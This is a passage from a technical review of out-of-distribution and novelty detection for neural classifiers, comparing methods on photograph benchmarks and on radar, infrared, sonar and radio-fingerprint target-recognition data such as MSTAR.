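The ranking of methods also depended on the size of the problem. On handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method on clean images but gave the best probabilities on strongly rotated ones. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on ImageNet.

Results for unknown classes were less encouraging. Most methods gave confident predictions when networks trained on digits received images of letters. In a test on DNA sequences, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 unknown classes. Even for the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

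### Larger networks, newer designs and Bayesian averages

An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) in a single network. The wider network was no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion. However, doubling the filters only about quadruples the weights, so the wider network was still smaller than the ensemble. As noted earlier, Abe and colleagues found that one larger network improved predictions on broadly the same images as an ensemble did. These results don't settle whether five small networks are better than one large one, so an engineer would need to compare them on distorted images using the same amount of computation.

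Newer designs have not made novelty easier to detect either. In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues compared a 50-layer convolutional network with two vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. All three were trained on ImageNet. The transformers classified about 81% of known images correctly, compared with 76% for the convolutional network, but they had no clear advantage at detecting unknown classes. The two novelty scores that worked best on the convolutional network became much worse on the transformers, so a novelty detector needs to be tested again when its classifier is upgraded.

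Bayesian averaging can fail under changed conditions that an ordinary network handles well. Suppose 100 pixels along the border of every training image are black. The training data then provide no information about the weights attached to those pixels, so their posterior distribution remains equal to the prior. Ordinary training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, brings them close to zero, so a new sensor that produces a bright border has little effect on the network's output. A network sampled from the posterior instead multiplies each border pixel by a random weight. With a brightness of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the border adds a random amount of typical size 10 to every unit in the first layer, which can swamp the signal from the target. The average over many sampled networks could then be close to a guess for a tank that the ordinary network still recognises.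 A deep ensemble avoids this problem if its members are trained with weight decay.

### How novelty detectors rank

Comparing novelty detectors across papers is difficult, because researchers have used different test images and sometimes tuned their methods on them. Zhang and colleagues ran about 40 methods under the same rules and tuned them on unknown classes that did not appear in the test. The table gives AUROC for some of them, with a 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and the 50-layer one on ImageNet:

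| Method | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
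| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

No method performed best on every benchmark. ASH, which removes most of the activity in a late layer of the network before computing a score, was the best of these methods on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis distance did reasonably well on CIFAR-10 but was barely better than guessing on near OOD images for ImageNet. Some smaller differences are not meaningful, such as the half-point gap between softmax and energy on CIFAR-10, which is about as large as the variation between training runs.

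On ImageNet, ASH beats the 2016 softmax baseline by more than ten points for far OOD images but by only about two for near ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this difference is partly because researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far OOD images. The best result on near OOD images, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with a training technique that mixes altered copies of each photograph and was not designed for novelty detection.

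In these figures, only clean photographs count as known. When Zhang and colleagues also counted distorted and restyled photographs of the trained classes as known, the near-OOD AUROC of the softmax baseline on ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods lost more than ten points. The detectors they tested often flagged objects from the trained classes as unknown when the photographs were distorted or restyled.

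#### Training on outliers at larger scale

Outlier exposure has the best CIFAR-10 result in the table, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it on the full ImageNet benchmark because they could not find enough outliers that did not overlap with the test classes. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, tested it on three tasks built from ImageNet classes, in which the known, outlier and unknown classes become progressively more alike. They trained every network from scratch so that none had seen the unknown classes before. Their main measure scores how well a system classifies known images while rejecting unknown ones.

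On small photographs, training with outliers raised this measure by up to 5.9 points over an ordinary network that used the softmax score. On the hardest ImageNet task, outlier exposure did worse than the ordinary network with most novelty scores. The networks still separated known from unknown images well, but they were worse at telling the known classes apart.

Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the feature vectors. The easiest way for a network to give an outlier equal probabilities for all known classes is to shrink its features towards zero, where all logits are nearly equal. If some known classes look like the outliers, their features shrink too. In a demonstration with handwritten characters, some outliers resembled the digits 1 and 9. Depending on the method and score, the networks recognised and accepted only 58% to 89% of the 1s, but more than 96% of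 the digits other than 1 and 9. A radar classifier trained with civilian lorries as outliers could lose its ability to recognise military trucks in the same way.

Giving the outliers their own output class avoided this problem, because the network then needs large features to place an image in that class with confidence. With a score that uses the size of the features, this approach beat the ordinary network by 8.3 points on the hardest task. The outliers and the unknown classes were also more alike in the harder ImageNet tasks, so this result fits the earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, in which an extra class caught only objects resembling its training examples.

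#### Telling similar types apart

Most benchmarks test whether a detector can separate dissimilar objects, such as dogs and bottles, while a target classifier may have to separate two versions of one vehicle. The closest experiment to this task on photographs uses collections of aircraft, car and bird types, with some types left out of training as unknowns. The benchmark divides the unknown types into easy and hard by how closely they resemble the known ones. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training with methods that pull each class into a compact cluster of features.

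With ordinary training and the softmax score, the AUROC for unknown aircraft was 77% on the easy types and 75% on the hard ones. The best of the specialised methods raised it to 87% on the easy types but only to 78% on the hard ones. The best results for easy and hard types were 91% and 82% for cars, and 83% and 73% for birds. These networks were otherwise capable, and the best named about 86% of the known aircraft correctly.

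### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better novelty scores cannot fix this, because a classifier learns whatever separates its trained classes and a score can use only what the classifier has learned. They tested the claim by training a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showing it dogs. In the network's features, dogs overlapped almost completely with cats, because the training task didn't require the network to tell them apart. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

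Li and colleagues ran a larger experiment to measure how much of the error any score could remove. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and extracted features for known images and for three collections of novel ones. They then trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on both sets of features and tested it on held-out images. Its training data included the novel classes it had to detect, an advantage no real detector has. On the hardest collection, it still could not cleanly separate known from novel images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible because two images with the same features must get the same score from any method that uses only those features.

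That label is somewhat too strong. The oracle uses only a flat boundary through the features, and a curved one might separate images that the flat one cannot. The oracle's error therefore estimates what the features can support but does not prove a limit.

The second part of the error comes from features that vary for reasons unrelated to novelty. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best revealed a given novel collection, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But the directions that revealed one collection made detection worse on the others, so an engineer who doesn't know what the novel objects will look like cannot choose the right directions in advance.

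Scores based on logits can also fail. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network may split its confidence among them. Li and colleagues found that such photographs, though familiar, were hard to separate from novel ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also made the opposite error, assigning as much confidence to pictures of striped textures as to known objects. Across 14 networks and three novel collections, the softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so about two in three novel images were accepted as known.

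#### Ensembling, scale and outlier exposure

Li and colleagues also argue against ensembles, one of the usual remedies, mainly because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the model trains on more known images. To test this, they trained a Bayesian last layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a network already trained on ImageNet. As they added more images, the layer became worse at detecting novel inputs, and its performance approached that of a single network. They did not run the same test on a full deep ensemble, whose members can also differ in their features.

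Results improved slowly with scale. Even with features from the largest network tested, which was trained on a huge collection of internet images, the oracle's error was more than 5% on the hardest dataset. The best available score performed well below the oracle at every network size.

Outlier exposure improved the detection of most unknown classes but not of handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the outliers in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on photographs of known classes that came from other sources or had been distorted. Training a network to give low confidence on a wide range of images also lowered its confidence on familiar objects in new conditions. The lost accuracy could matter more to an operator than the better detection, because changed conditions are likely to be far more common than new vehicles.

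#### When detectors work well

An out-of-distribution detector can be useful even if it measures something other than novelty, as long as its scores usually separate novel objects from known ones. They do this best when the novel objects are plainly different from the known ones. Zhang and colleagues report far-OOD AUROCs above 95% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which is good evidence that the approach has some value. A detector that reliably flagged patches of clutter or damaged images would spare an operator some false targets, even if it missed a new type of tank.

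Detectors also do well when the designers can guess what the novel objects will be like. On a benchmark with 100 known classes, outlier exposure scored 88.3% on near OOD images, while the best methods without outliers scored about 81%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the training outliers resembled one of the near test collections. The outliers did not resemble the far images, and several methods without outliers did better on those.

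Another reply is that the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks is an extreme case. A network trained on a thousand classes has to learn many more features, and some of those will also distinguish objects it has never seen. Li and colleagues partly accept this, and recommend extensive training over many classes to anyone who uses a supervised classifier to detect novelty. This is of limited help for a classifier of ten vehicles, which is much closer to the three-class network than to one trained on ImageNet.

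Their criticism is therefore weakest when an operator wants to detect objects that differ from the trained classes in obvious ways, and strongest when the operator wants to detect a vehicle whose distinguishing marks the network never had a reason to learn. In the aircraft results, specialised training gained ten points on easy types and about three on hard ones, which suggests how large the difference is.

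### What large pretrained models change

An engineer can address the shortage of features by starting from a model already trained on millions of varied images, freezing it, and training only a small classifier on its features. Two common choices are CLIP, which learned to match internet images with their captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels.

Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP and DINOv2 with an ordinary network of the same size trained on ImageNet. Even without further training, CLIP was much better at detecting far OOD images, but its results on near ones were mixed. DINOv2 with a single trained layer beat the ordinary network in every detection test and in accuracy on known classes. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the largest version of DINOv2 accepted 56% of the hardest novel images as known at the standard threshold when scored by softmax, and 45% when scored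 by maximum logit. A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet accepted 77% and 80%, respectively.

A small study in December 2025 found an even wider gap. Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, took six CIFAR-10 classes as known and four as unknown, and trained one layer on top of three frozen models. The table gives their AUROC figures for two of the models:

| Score | Frozen ResNet-50 | Frozen CLIP |
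|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 60.1% | 84.5% |
| Energy | 64.6% | 87.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48.1% | 87.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 52.6% | 88.0% |

With ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, whether the detector worked depended on the choice of score, and the two distance scores performed close to chance. With CLIP, all four scores were within four points of each other. Feature quality mattered more than the choice of score. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unknown images, the softmax score falsely flagged 87% of the known images with ResNet-50 and 40% with CLIP.

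The 60% figure is weak evidence about convolutional networks in general, because Bhatti and colleagues froze the ResNet-50 and so did not adapt it to CIFAR-10's tiny images. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network of the same family on CIFAR-10 and obtained 88% on near OOD images. The two experiments used different unknown classes, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but freezing the network probably accounts for much of the difference.

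The more serious problem is that the "unknown" classes in the study by Bhatti and colleagues were almost certainly not new to the model. They were frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and a model trained on internet images has almost certainly seen thousands of each. Only the final layer was trained without them. Li and colleagues found direct evidence of this effect when they compared 54 networks. Up to an ImageNet accuracy of about 75%, detection of novel images improved almost linearly with accuracy. Some of the best networks then showed a sudden jump in detection with almost no change in accuracy. Those networks had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the supposedly novel images came.

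Pretraining that covers a benchmark's out-of-distribution classes is fair if it also covers the unfamiliar objects that the classifier meets in use. A model pretrained on pictures of almost every civilian vehicle may well recognise that a bus is not one of ten military targets, although nobody trained the final layer on buses. But the benchmark result then measures how much of the world the pretraining covered. It is weaker evidence of how the model will handle a vehicle that an enemy has kept out of public images.

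### From photographs to radar and infrared targets

Photograph benchmarks are more reliable for ruling out a method than for showing that it will work. A score that cannot separate dogs from cats under laboratory conditions is unlikely to do better with variants of a tank. Good results on photographs are weaker evidence, because the ranking of methods already changes from one collection of photographs to another. Van den Bergh and colleagues conclude that small benchmarks do not predict large-scale performance for methods trained with outliers.

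Moving to a different type of data can be harder still. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (*Trust Issues*, 2020) tested ensembles, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and other methods on networks that predicted from hospital records whether intensive-care patients would die. In one test they multiplied a single measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Larger factors should make a record easier to flag as novel, but for most methods the AUROC fell to well below 50% because the networks became more confident as the value grew. This is what one would expect from the theorem of Hein and colleagues on ReLU networks.

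Bayes by Backprop was among the few exceptions, but it was also by far the worst at predicting deaths. In a second test, Ulmer and colleagues left whole groups of patients out of training, such as those with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment. No method reliably detected the missing groups, except newborns, whose records differed most from the rest. The results for near and far photographs were similar, but here the methods gained almost nothing on groups that resembled the training data.

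Radar and infrared images vary in ways that adding blur, fog or noise to photographs does not reproduce. Blur and fog degrade a photograph but leave a vehicle's outline in place, whereas a new radar angle can change the vehicle's strongest echoes. An ensemble that stays calibrated under blur may therefore not stay calibrated at a new depression angle. In infrared images, a vehicle's brightness depends on its temperature, so the same truck can look different after a long drive and after a night in the open.

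The benefit of pretraining may not carry over to radar either. CLIP and DINOv2 learned mostly from ordinary pictures, and their features respond to colour, texture and shape, which a radar image shows differently or not at all. A comparable model for radar would need a similarly varied collection of radar images. Such collections exist for land and sea surfaces, but images of an adversary's newest vehicles are scarce and often secret.

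Finally, the builders of a photograph benchmark know which images are novel, so they can report an AUROC. An army may learn that a vehicle was novel only after someone has identified the wreck, and it may never learn about novel vehicles that its detector accepted as familiar.

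## Experiments on radar and sonar target data

Researchers have tested novelty detectors on radar images of vehicles much less often than on photographs. The 2025 review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* notes that this kind of detection has received relatively little attention in remote sensing. Most of the radar experiments use one small public collection, MSTAR, and their results vary widely with the type of novel input. Random noise is easy to detect, but an unfamiliar vehicle is much harder. Detectors can also flag a known vehicle as novel when it appears at a new angle.

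### What MSTAR measures

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a set of radar images of ten vehicle types: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released the images in the late 1990s. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), the set has more than 8,000 target images, each 128 pixels square, taken at elevation angles between 15 and 45 degrees.

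In the standard MSTAR test, researchers train a network on radar images taken at a 17-degree depression angle and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Networks now classify about 99% of the test images correctly. But the test images closely resemble the training images, because a two-degree change barely alters the echoes, the vehicle is always in the middle of the image, and both sets show the same ground.

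A network can often identify an MSTAR vehicle from the shared ground alone. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every image, then trained and tested a modern network on the remaining border of ground, 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network given only the vehicle reached 98.5%. Because the ground alone can also produce a high score, such a score does not prove that a network used the vehicle.

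Researchers have known about this problem since 2004. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces part of it to the ratio of target brightness to background brightness, which follows a similar pattern in the training and test images. Evening out these ratios reduced the background's influence, but large networks still learned from the background.

The same flaw could make a novelty detector look better than it is. If the ground reveals the vehicle type, a vehicle held out of training also appears on unfamiliar ground, and the detector may respond to the ground rather than the vehicle. In practice, a new enemy vehicle might stand on the same ground as the enemy's old ones, which would remove that cue.

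Results from different papers are also hard to compare. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, lists more than 17 versions of the standard MSTAR test and more than 33 versions of the harder tests. Two papers that report results "on MSTAR" may have used different vehicles at different angles.

### Vehicles held out of training

Inkawhich trained classifiers on seven randomly chosen MSTAR types and held out the other three as unknowns, averaging over 250 runs. He also tested the classifiers on simulated radar images of other vehicles, handwritten digits and random noise. The table gives the AUROC for classifiers trained on 25 labelled images per type, with and without outlier exposure (extra training on unrelated images, here mostly ships):

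| Novel inputs | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Three held-out MSTAR vehicles | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |

After ordinary training, a random noise image received a higher score than a known vehicle almost four times in five. Outlier exposure corrected this almost completely but raised the AUROC for held-out vehicles by only about two points. A paper that tested the same classifier only on noise and digits could therefore report near-perfect detection.

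The simulated vehicles are confusers, objects that resemble targets but are not any of the known types. The simulation imitates MSTAR's imaging conditions but varies the background. Detection was ten points better on roads than on grass, and the MSTAR vehicles stood in a grass field. The detector was therefore probably responding partly to the ground, which supports the suspicion about held-out vehicles.

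The number of labelled images had the largest effect on detecting held-out vehicles. With outlier exposure, AUROC for these vehicles was 56% with one image per type, 76% with ten and 84% with 25, while for noise it was above 98% throughout. A network needs many examples to learn a T-72's appearance in enough detail to distinguish it from a similar vehicle, but only a few to distinguish vehicles from noise. An army with few images of an enemy's vehicles would therefore be least able to detect new ones.

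#### When known and unknown vehicles swap roles

The choice of vehicles to hold out can decide the result. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Kyung-Hwan Lee and Kyung-Tae Kim trained a network on five MSTAR types (the 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70) and used the other five as unknowns. Softmax confidence separated the two groups fairly well. When they swapped the groups, the separation largely disappeared. The best threshold for dividing them hardly moved, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the failure.

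Scores computed from the network's features behaved in the same way. Lee and Kim compared the Mahalanobis distance on ordinary features with the same distance on "residuals", the differences between a new image's features and those of stored training images. Subtraction is meant to cancel background echoes that the images share. The table gives the AUROC for four choices of known vehicles, each with a quarter of the available training images:

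| Known vehicles | Ordinary features | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 91% | 87% |
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23-4 | 45% | 63% |
| Seven types, without the 2S1, BMP-2 and BTR-70 | 46% | 87% |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2 | 92% | 94% |

On ordinary features, the same method on the same collection ranged from very good to slightly worse than guessing. Residuals gave steadier results but still reached only 63% after the swap. One possible explanation is that the second group contains a bulldozer, a truck and an anti-aircraft gun, which a network can tell apart by coarse differences. It would then have little need to learn the finer features that distinguish one armoured carrier from another. The three-class experiment by Li and colleagues, in which a network trained on cats could not detect dogs, failed for a similar reason.

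Lee and Kim also set thresholds from training data alone, as an army would have to, and compared the resulting decisions with the AUROC. With all the training images of the first five types, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 93%. Its threshold accepted 99% of known vehicles but detected only 9% of unknown ones. With a tenth of the images, the AUROC was still 85%, but the detector flagged 98% of known vehicles as unknown, along with every vehicle that was. The scores ranked the vehicles well in both cases, but neither threshold was useful. The AUROC does not measure whether a good threshold can be set from the training data, and with few images it could not be.

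### Known vehicles in new conditions

A detector's false alarms depend on how much a known vehicle's image changes with imaging conditions. Shaya measured this on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle, five kinds of scene and depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. He kept the training data at 230 images per type and varied the depression angles they came from. Networks trained and tested at the same single angle were 83% to 89% accurate. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

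Spreading the same 230 images over more angles didn't help. With the nearest training angle 15 degrees away, the average was 58% for one training angle and 56% for three, because images from distant angles replaced more useful ones.

Shaya also tested an incomplete reference library, such as an army is likely to have. Most vehicle types had training images from the test angle, but a few did not. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network correctly classified only 9.0% of images of the missing types, compared with 22.4% when no type had images from the test angle. It assigned most images of the missing types to types it had learned at that angle, presumably because it associated steep views with those vehicles. A novelty detector may be of little help here, because steep views are no longer unfamiliar to the network and the angle alone is less likely to trigger an alarm.

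Changing the scene reduced accuracy even more. Networks trained on images from sandstone and bare soil scenes correctly classified 96.8% of held-out images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of images from factories, streets and woodland. Removing the background from all images raised the second figure to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors in the new scenes.

In Shaya's tests, pretraining on about 180,000 radar images did not teach SARATR-X to ignore the ground, though in principle it might have. On MSTAR images with the vehicle blanked out, the model still identified the vehicle correctly 79.2% of the time, six points more than the network pretrained on photographs. After the change of scene, its accuracy on full images was only 16.8%. Shaya warns against ranking the two networks on this result because they rank in the opposite order on the official benchmark, but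 neither came close to ignoring the ground.

#### Does a flag predict a wrong answer?

A flag on a known vehicle would still be useful if it marked answers likely to be wrong. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested this at US Navy and Air Force laboratories in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained 50 networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types and added heavy random noise to the images. The noise raised average accuracy on real images from between 11% and 26% to between 73% and 92%.

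They then applied the nearest-neighbour novelty score, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of images like those used in training. The table gives the share of images flagged for four of the networks:

| Test images | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| New simulated images with noise | 1.3% to 1.6% |
| Simulated images without noise | 48% to 92% |
| Real MSTAR images from similar angles | 16% to 32% |
| Real MSTAR images from 30 degrees | 82% to 96% |
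| Photographs of household objects | 100% |
| Random noise | 100% |

The threshold resembles the conformal novelty test, which limits false alarms only for images that are exchangeable with the calibration images. False alarms stayed roughly within the limit for new noisy images but far exceeded it for every other kind of image of a known vehicle.

More surprisingly, the networks classified the noise-free simulated images accurately, although the detector flagged most of them. They were less accurate on real images from similar angles, although the detector flagged fewer of those. At 30 degrees, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate of the four. The 30-degree comparison used only 114 images of two vehicle types, but it agrees with the other results. Rainey and colleagues conclude that novelty detection cannot substitute for a measure of accuracy.

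Distance from the training data does not indicate whether an image is harder to classify. Noise-free images were unlike anything in the noisy training set but were easier to classify, so an operator who discarded every flagged answer would have lost many correct ones. The inputs that belonged to no trained class were all far OOD, so the 100% detection rates do not measure how well the method detects unfamiliar vehicles.

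### One threshold for two kinds of shift

Detecting unknown classes can conflict with generalisation, the ability to keep recognising known classes in new conditions. Inkawhich plotted novelty scores for known and held-out vehicles under standard conditions, and for known vehicles at 30 degrees. Under standard conditions, the known vehicles scored clearly higher than the held-out ones. The known vehicles at 30 degrees scored about as low as the held-out vehicles.

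Invented numbers make the consequence easier to follow. Suppose each group has 100 images. The numbers give an AUROC of 84% for known vehicles at the familiar angle against unknown vehicles, the same as in Inkawhich's experiment:

| Score | Known, familiar angle | Known, 30 degrees | Unknown vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 15 |
| Middle | 15 | 60 | 50 |
| Low | 5 | 20 | 35 |

Accepting only high scores keeps 80 of the known vehicles at the familiar angle and lets 15 unknown ones through, but it rejects 80 of the 100 known vehicles at 30 degrees. Accepting middle scores as well recovers 60 of those 80 but lets another 50 unknown vehicles through. No threshold accepts most of the known vehicles at 30 degrees and rejects most of the unknown ones, because the two groups have nearly the same distribution of scores.

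Suppose a drone changes its approach and views 1,000 known vehicles and 10 unknown ones, with the scores in the last two columns. The strict threshold flags about 800 known vehicles and eight or nine unknown ones, so about 1% of its alerts are correct. The lenient threshold flags about 200 known vehicles and misses six or seven of the unknown ones.

The conflict arises because the same score falls in two cases that call for opposite responses. It falls when a steeper angle changes the echoes of a vehicle type that the network was trained on, and when the vehicle is of a new type. A strict threshold also withholds many correct answers. In a separate test with four vehicle types and 25 labelled images of each, Inkawhich's classifier with outlier exposure was still right 81% of the time at 30 degrees.

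A radar records its own depression angle, so an engineer could set a separate threshold for each angle. Inkawhich's plot does not show whether this would work, because it compares known vehicles at 30 degrees with unknown vehicles at a familiar angle. Unknown vehicles at 30 degrees might score lower still, in which case a threshold could separate some of them from the known vehicles. The method would need images of the known vehicles from each angle, which an engineer could also use for training. Like reweighting by angle, it would not help with unrecorded changes such as camouflage.

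#### A proposed escape

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, argue that the conflict is built into common training methods but that a different method can avoid it. They begin with a theorem about classifiers that use softmax confidence as the novelty score. Let L be the average outlier-exposure loss on unknown classes, which is lowest, at log K, when the classifier gives all K classes equal probability. The theorem then bounds the error on known classes in changed conditions from below:

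error ≥ C − √2 · √(L − log K) − 2d.

C is a constant for the problem, and d measures how differently networks of the given kind can behave on known classes in changed conditions and on unknown classes. As training improves detection, L falls towards log K, the middle term shrinks to zero, and the lowest possible error rises to C − 2d.

If d is large, the bound is harmless, because the network can treat unknown vehicles differently from known vehicles in new conditions. If d is small, making the network uncertain about the unknown vehicles also makes it uncertain about the known ones. Zhang, Feng and colleagues expect d to be limited in practice, because unknown classes are so varied that some will resemble known objects in new conditions. Inkawhich's overlapping scores suggest that this can happen with radar images of vehicles.

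Their remedy trains a Dirichlet network on stand-in outliers, lowering its total concentration but keeping the class probabilities as they were. The probabilities remain available for naming known objects, and the concentration serves as the novelty score. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with random noise as the changed condition:

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images | Novel images accepted as known |
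|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, softmax score | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Training for equal probabilities on outliers | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Proposed method | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

The usual training with outliers lowered accuracy on noisy images by 15 points, while the proposed method did not lower it. On a harder test with 200 ImageNet classes, the method kept its accuracy on noisy images but still classified 49% of novel images as known, compared with 58% for ordinary training.

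This is an improvement, but it solves a different problem from Inkawhich's. In the accuracy column, a noisy photograph of a dog is a success if the network names it "dog", whether or not the novelty score would have flagged it. The last column uses a threshold set on clean images and covers only unknown classes. Neither column measures how many noisy photographs of known objects the detector would flag, which is the number an operator needs. In the radar experiment, the problem was that the scores overlapped. Outlier exposure hardly affected accuracy there, lowering it from 82% to 81% at 30 degrees in the test with four vehicle types.

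Separating the two outputs makes a solution possible, since the novelty score no longer has to follow the confidence. But the training does nothing to keep the concentration high for a tank at a steeper angle. The method also needs stand-in outliers, and a radar experiment would have to show that it works on unknown vehicles that differ from those outliers.

### Uncertainty maps of whole scenes

A weapon system has to find vehicles among trees, buildings and shadows, not just classify images with one vehicle in the middle, and most of its inputs are clutter. Blomerus, Cilliers and colleagues (2022), in *Feedback-Assisted Automatic Target and Clutter Discrimination Using a Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network*, applied a Bayesian neural network to four large radar scenes from a NATO research group, which came from a different sensor and different places than MSTAR. The network was a detector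 with two classes, target and clutter. Its target examples came from MSTAR, and its clutter examples came from parts of the NATO scenes without vehicles.

The network classified a small window at every position in each scene and estimated the epistemic uncertainty there. Blomerus and colleagues overlaid these estimates on the scene as a heat map, with brighter areas more uncertain. They propose that a system could withhold uncertain answers and pass those cases to a person.

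In both scenes shown in the paper, the brightest regions of the uncertainty maps lay over the real targets. Blomerus and colleagues explain that the predicted class always had the highest uncertainty, as in their earlier single-image examples. Forests, deep shadows and buildings were also bright. An operator who read brightness as a warning would therefore distrust correct detections, and a system that withheld uncertain answers would tend to withhold them.

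The training data may contribute to this uncertainty. All targets came from one radar and all clutter from another, so the network could have separated the classes partly by differences between the sensors. A real vehicle in a NATO scene would then combine the shape of a target with the texture of clutter.

Blomerus and colleagues also used the uncertainty to improve the detector. They collected windows that the network had classified wrongly with high certainty and trained it further on them, at a much lower learning rate. The table compares this with training on randomly chosen windows and on all available ones:

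| Further training | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 8.6% | 0.0147 |
| Confident errors | 79.7% | 9.2% | 0.0129 |
| Random windows | 78.3% | 8.8% | 0.0127 |
| All available windows | 72.0% | 8.4% | 0.0180 |

The confident errors gave the best precision and recall, but random windows cut false positives slightly more. The precision figures varied by 15 to 19 points around their averages, far more than the differences between the rows, so the experiment does not establish that choosing confident errors helps. The abstract reports an 11.8% gain in recall and a 7.1% cut in false positives, but the two percentages are swapped in the paper's results.

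The paper reports a recall of 9% but also states that the detector found most of the targets. Both can be true if recall counts overlapping windows rather than vehicles, which seems the most likely reading.

On MSTAR, the Bayesian network detected targets with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for an ordinary network of the same design. It was also slower, taking about 7 milliseconds per window instead of 0.6, so a map of 44 by 34 windows would take about ten seconds instead of one. The feedback step requires someone to know which answers were wrong. Blomerus and colleagues suggest that an army could use the part of an enemy formation that its own forces have already identified by eye for this.

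### Radio transmitters and sonar

The conflict between recognition and rejection also appears outside imaging. Small imperfections in a radio transmitter's hardware leave a "fingerprint" in its signal that a classifier can learn to identify. The receiver adds its own distortions, so changing the receiver acts like changing the viewing angle. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*, trained classifiers on 37 WiFi transmitters and tested them on a second receiver with 77 unknown transmitters added. This is a near-OOD test because the unknown devices were also WiFi transmitters.

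They describe two opposite errors. The new receiver lowers confidence on known devices, which leads the system to reject them. The standard remedy trains the network to produce similar features for both receivers, but this can also pull unknown devices towards the known ones. All the methods in the table could use 20 labelled signals from each known transmitter on the new receiver. The last column gives the share of unknown devices accepted when the threshold lets through 90% of known signals on the new receiver:

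| Method | Known devices named correctly | Unknown devices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 77% | 76% |
| Alignment of the two receivers, with Weibull rejection | 90% | 30% |
| Distance from known devices (MeDAE) | 84% | 10% |
| Combined method (CRODA-ST) | 91% | 5% |

OpenMax had accepted only 26% of unknown devices on the original receiver. Alignment restored recognition but still accepted three in ten unknown devices. The distance method rejected more unknown devices but correctly identified fewer known ones.

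The combined method of Yao and colleagues did best on both measures. It pulls together signals from the same transmitter on both receivers and trains the network so that its confidence hardly changes when a signal changes slightly. With a threshold set only on the original receiver, to keep 80% of its known signals, the method accepted less than 1% of unknown devices on the new receiver.

This is the best evidence among these experiments that a system can both recognise known classes in new conditions and reject unknown ones. The result depended on labelled examples of every known class from the new conditions. A network's owner can collect these in a few milliseconds when registering each device. An army can do the same for its own radios, but it would rarely have labelled signals from every enemy transmitter recorded on a newly installed receiver.

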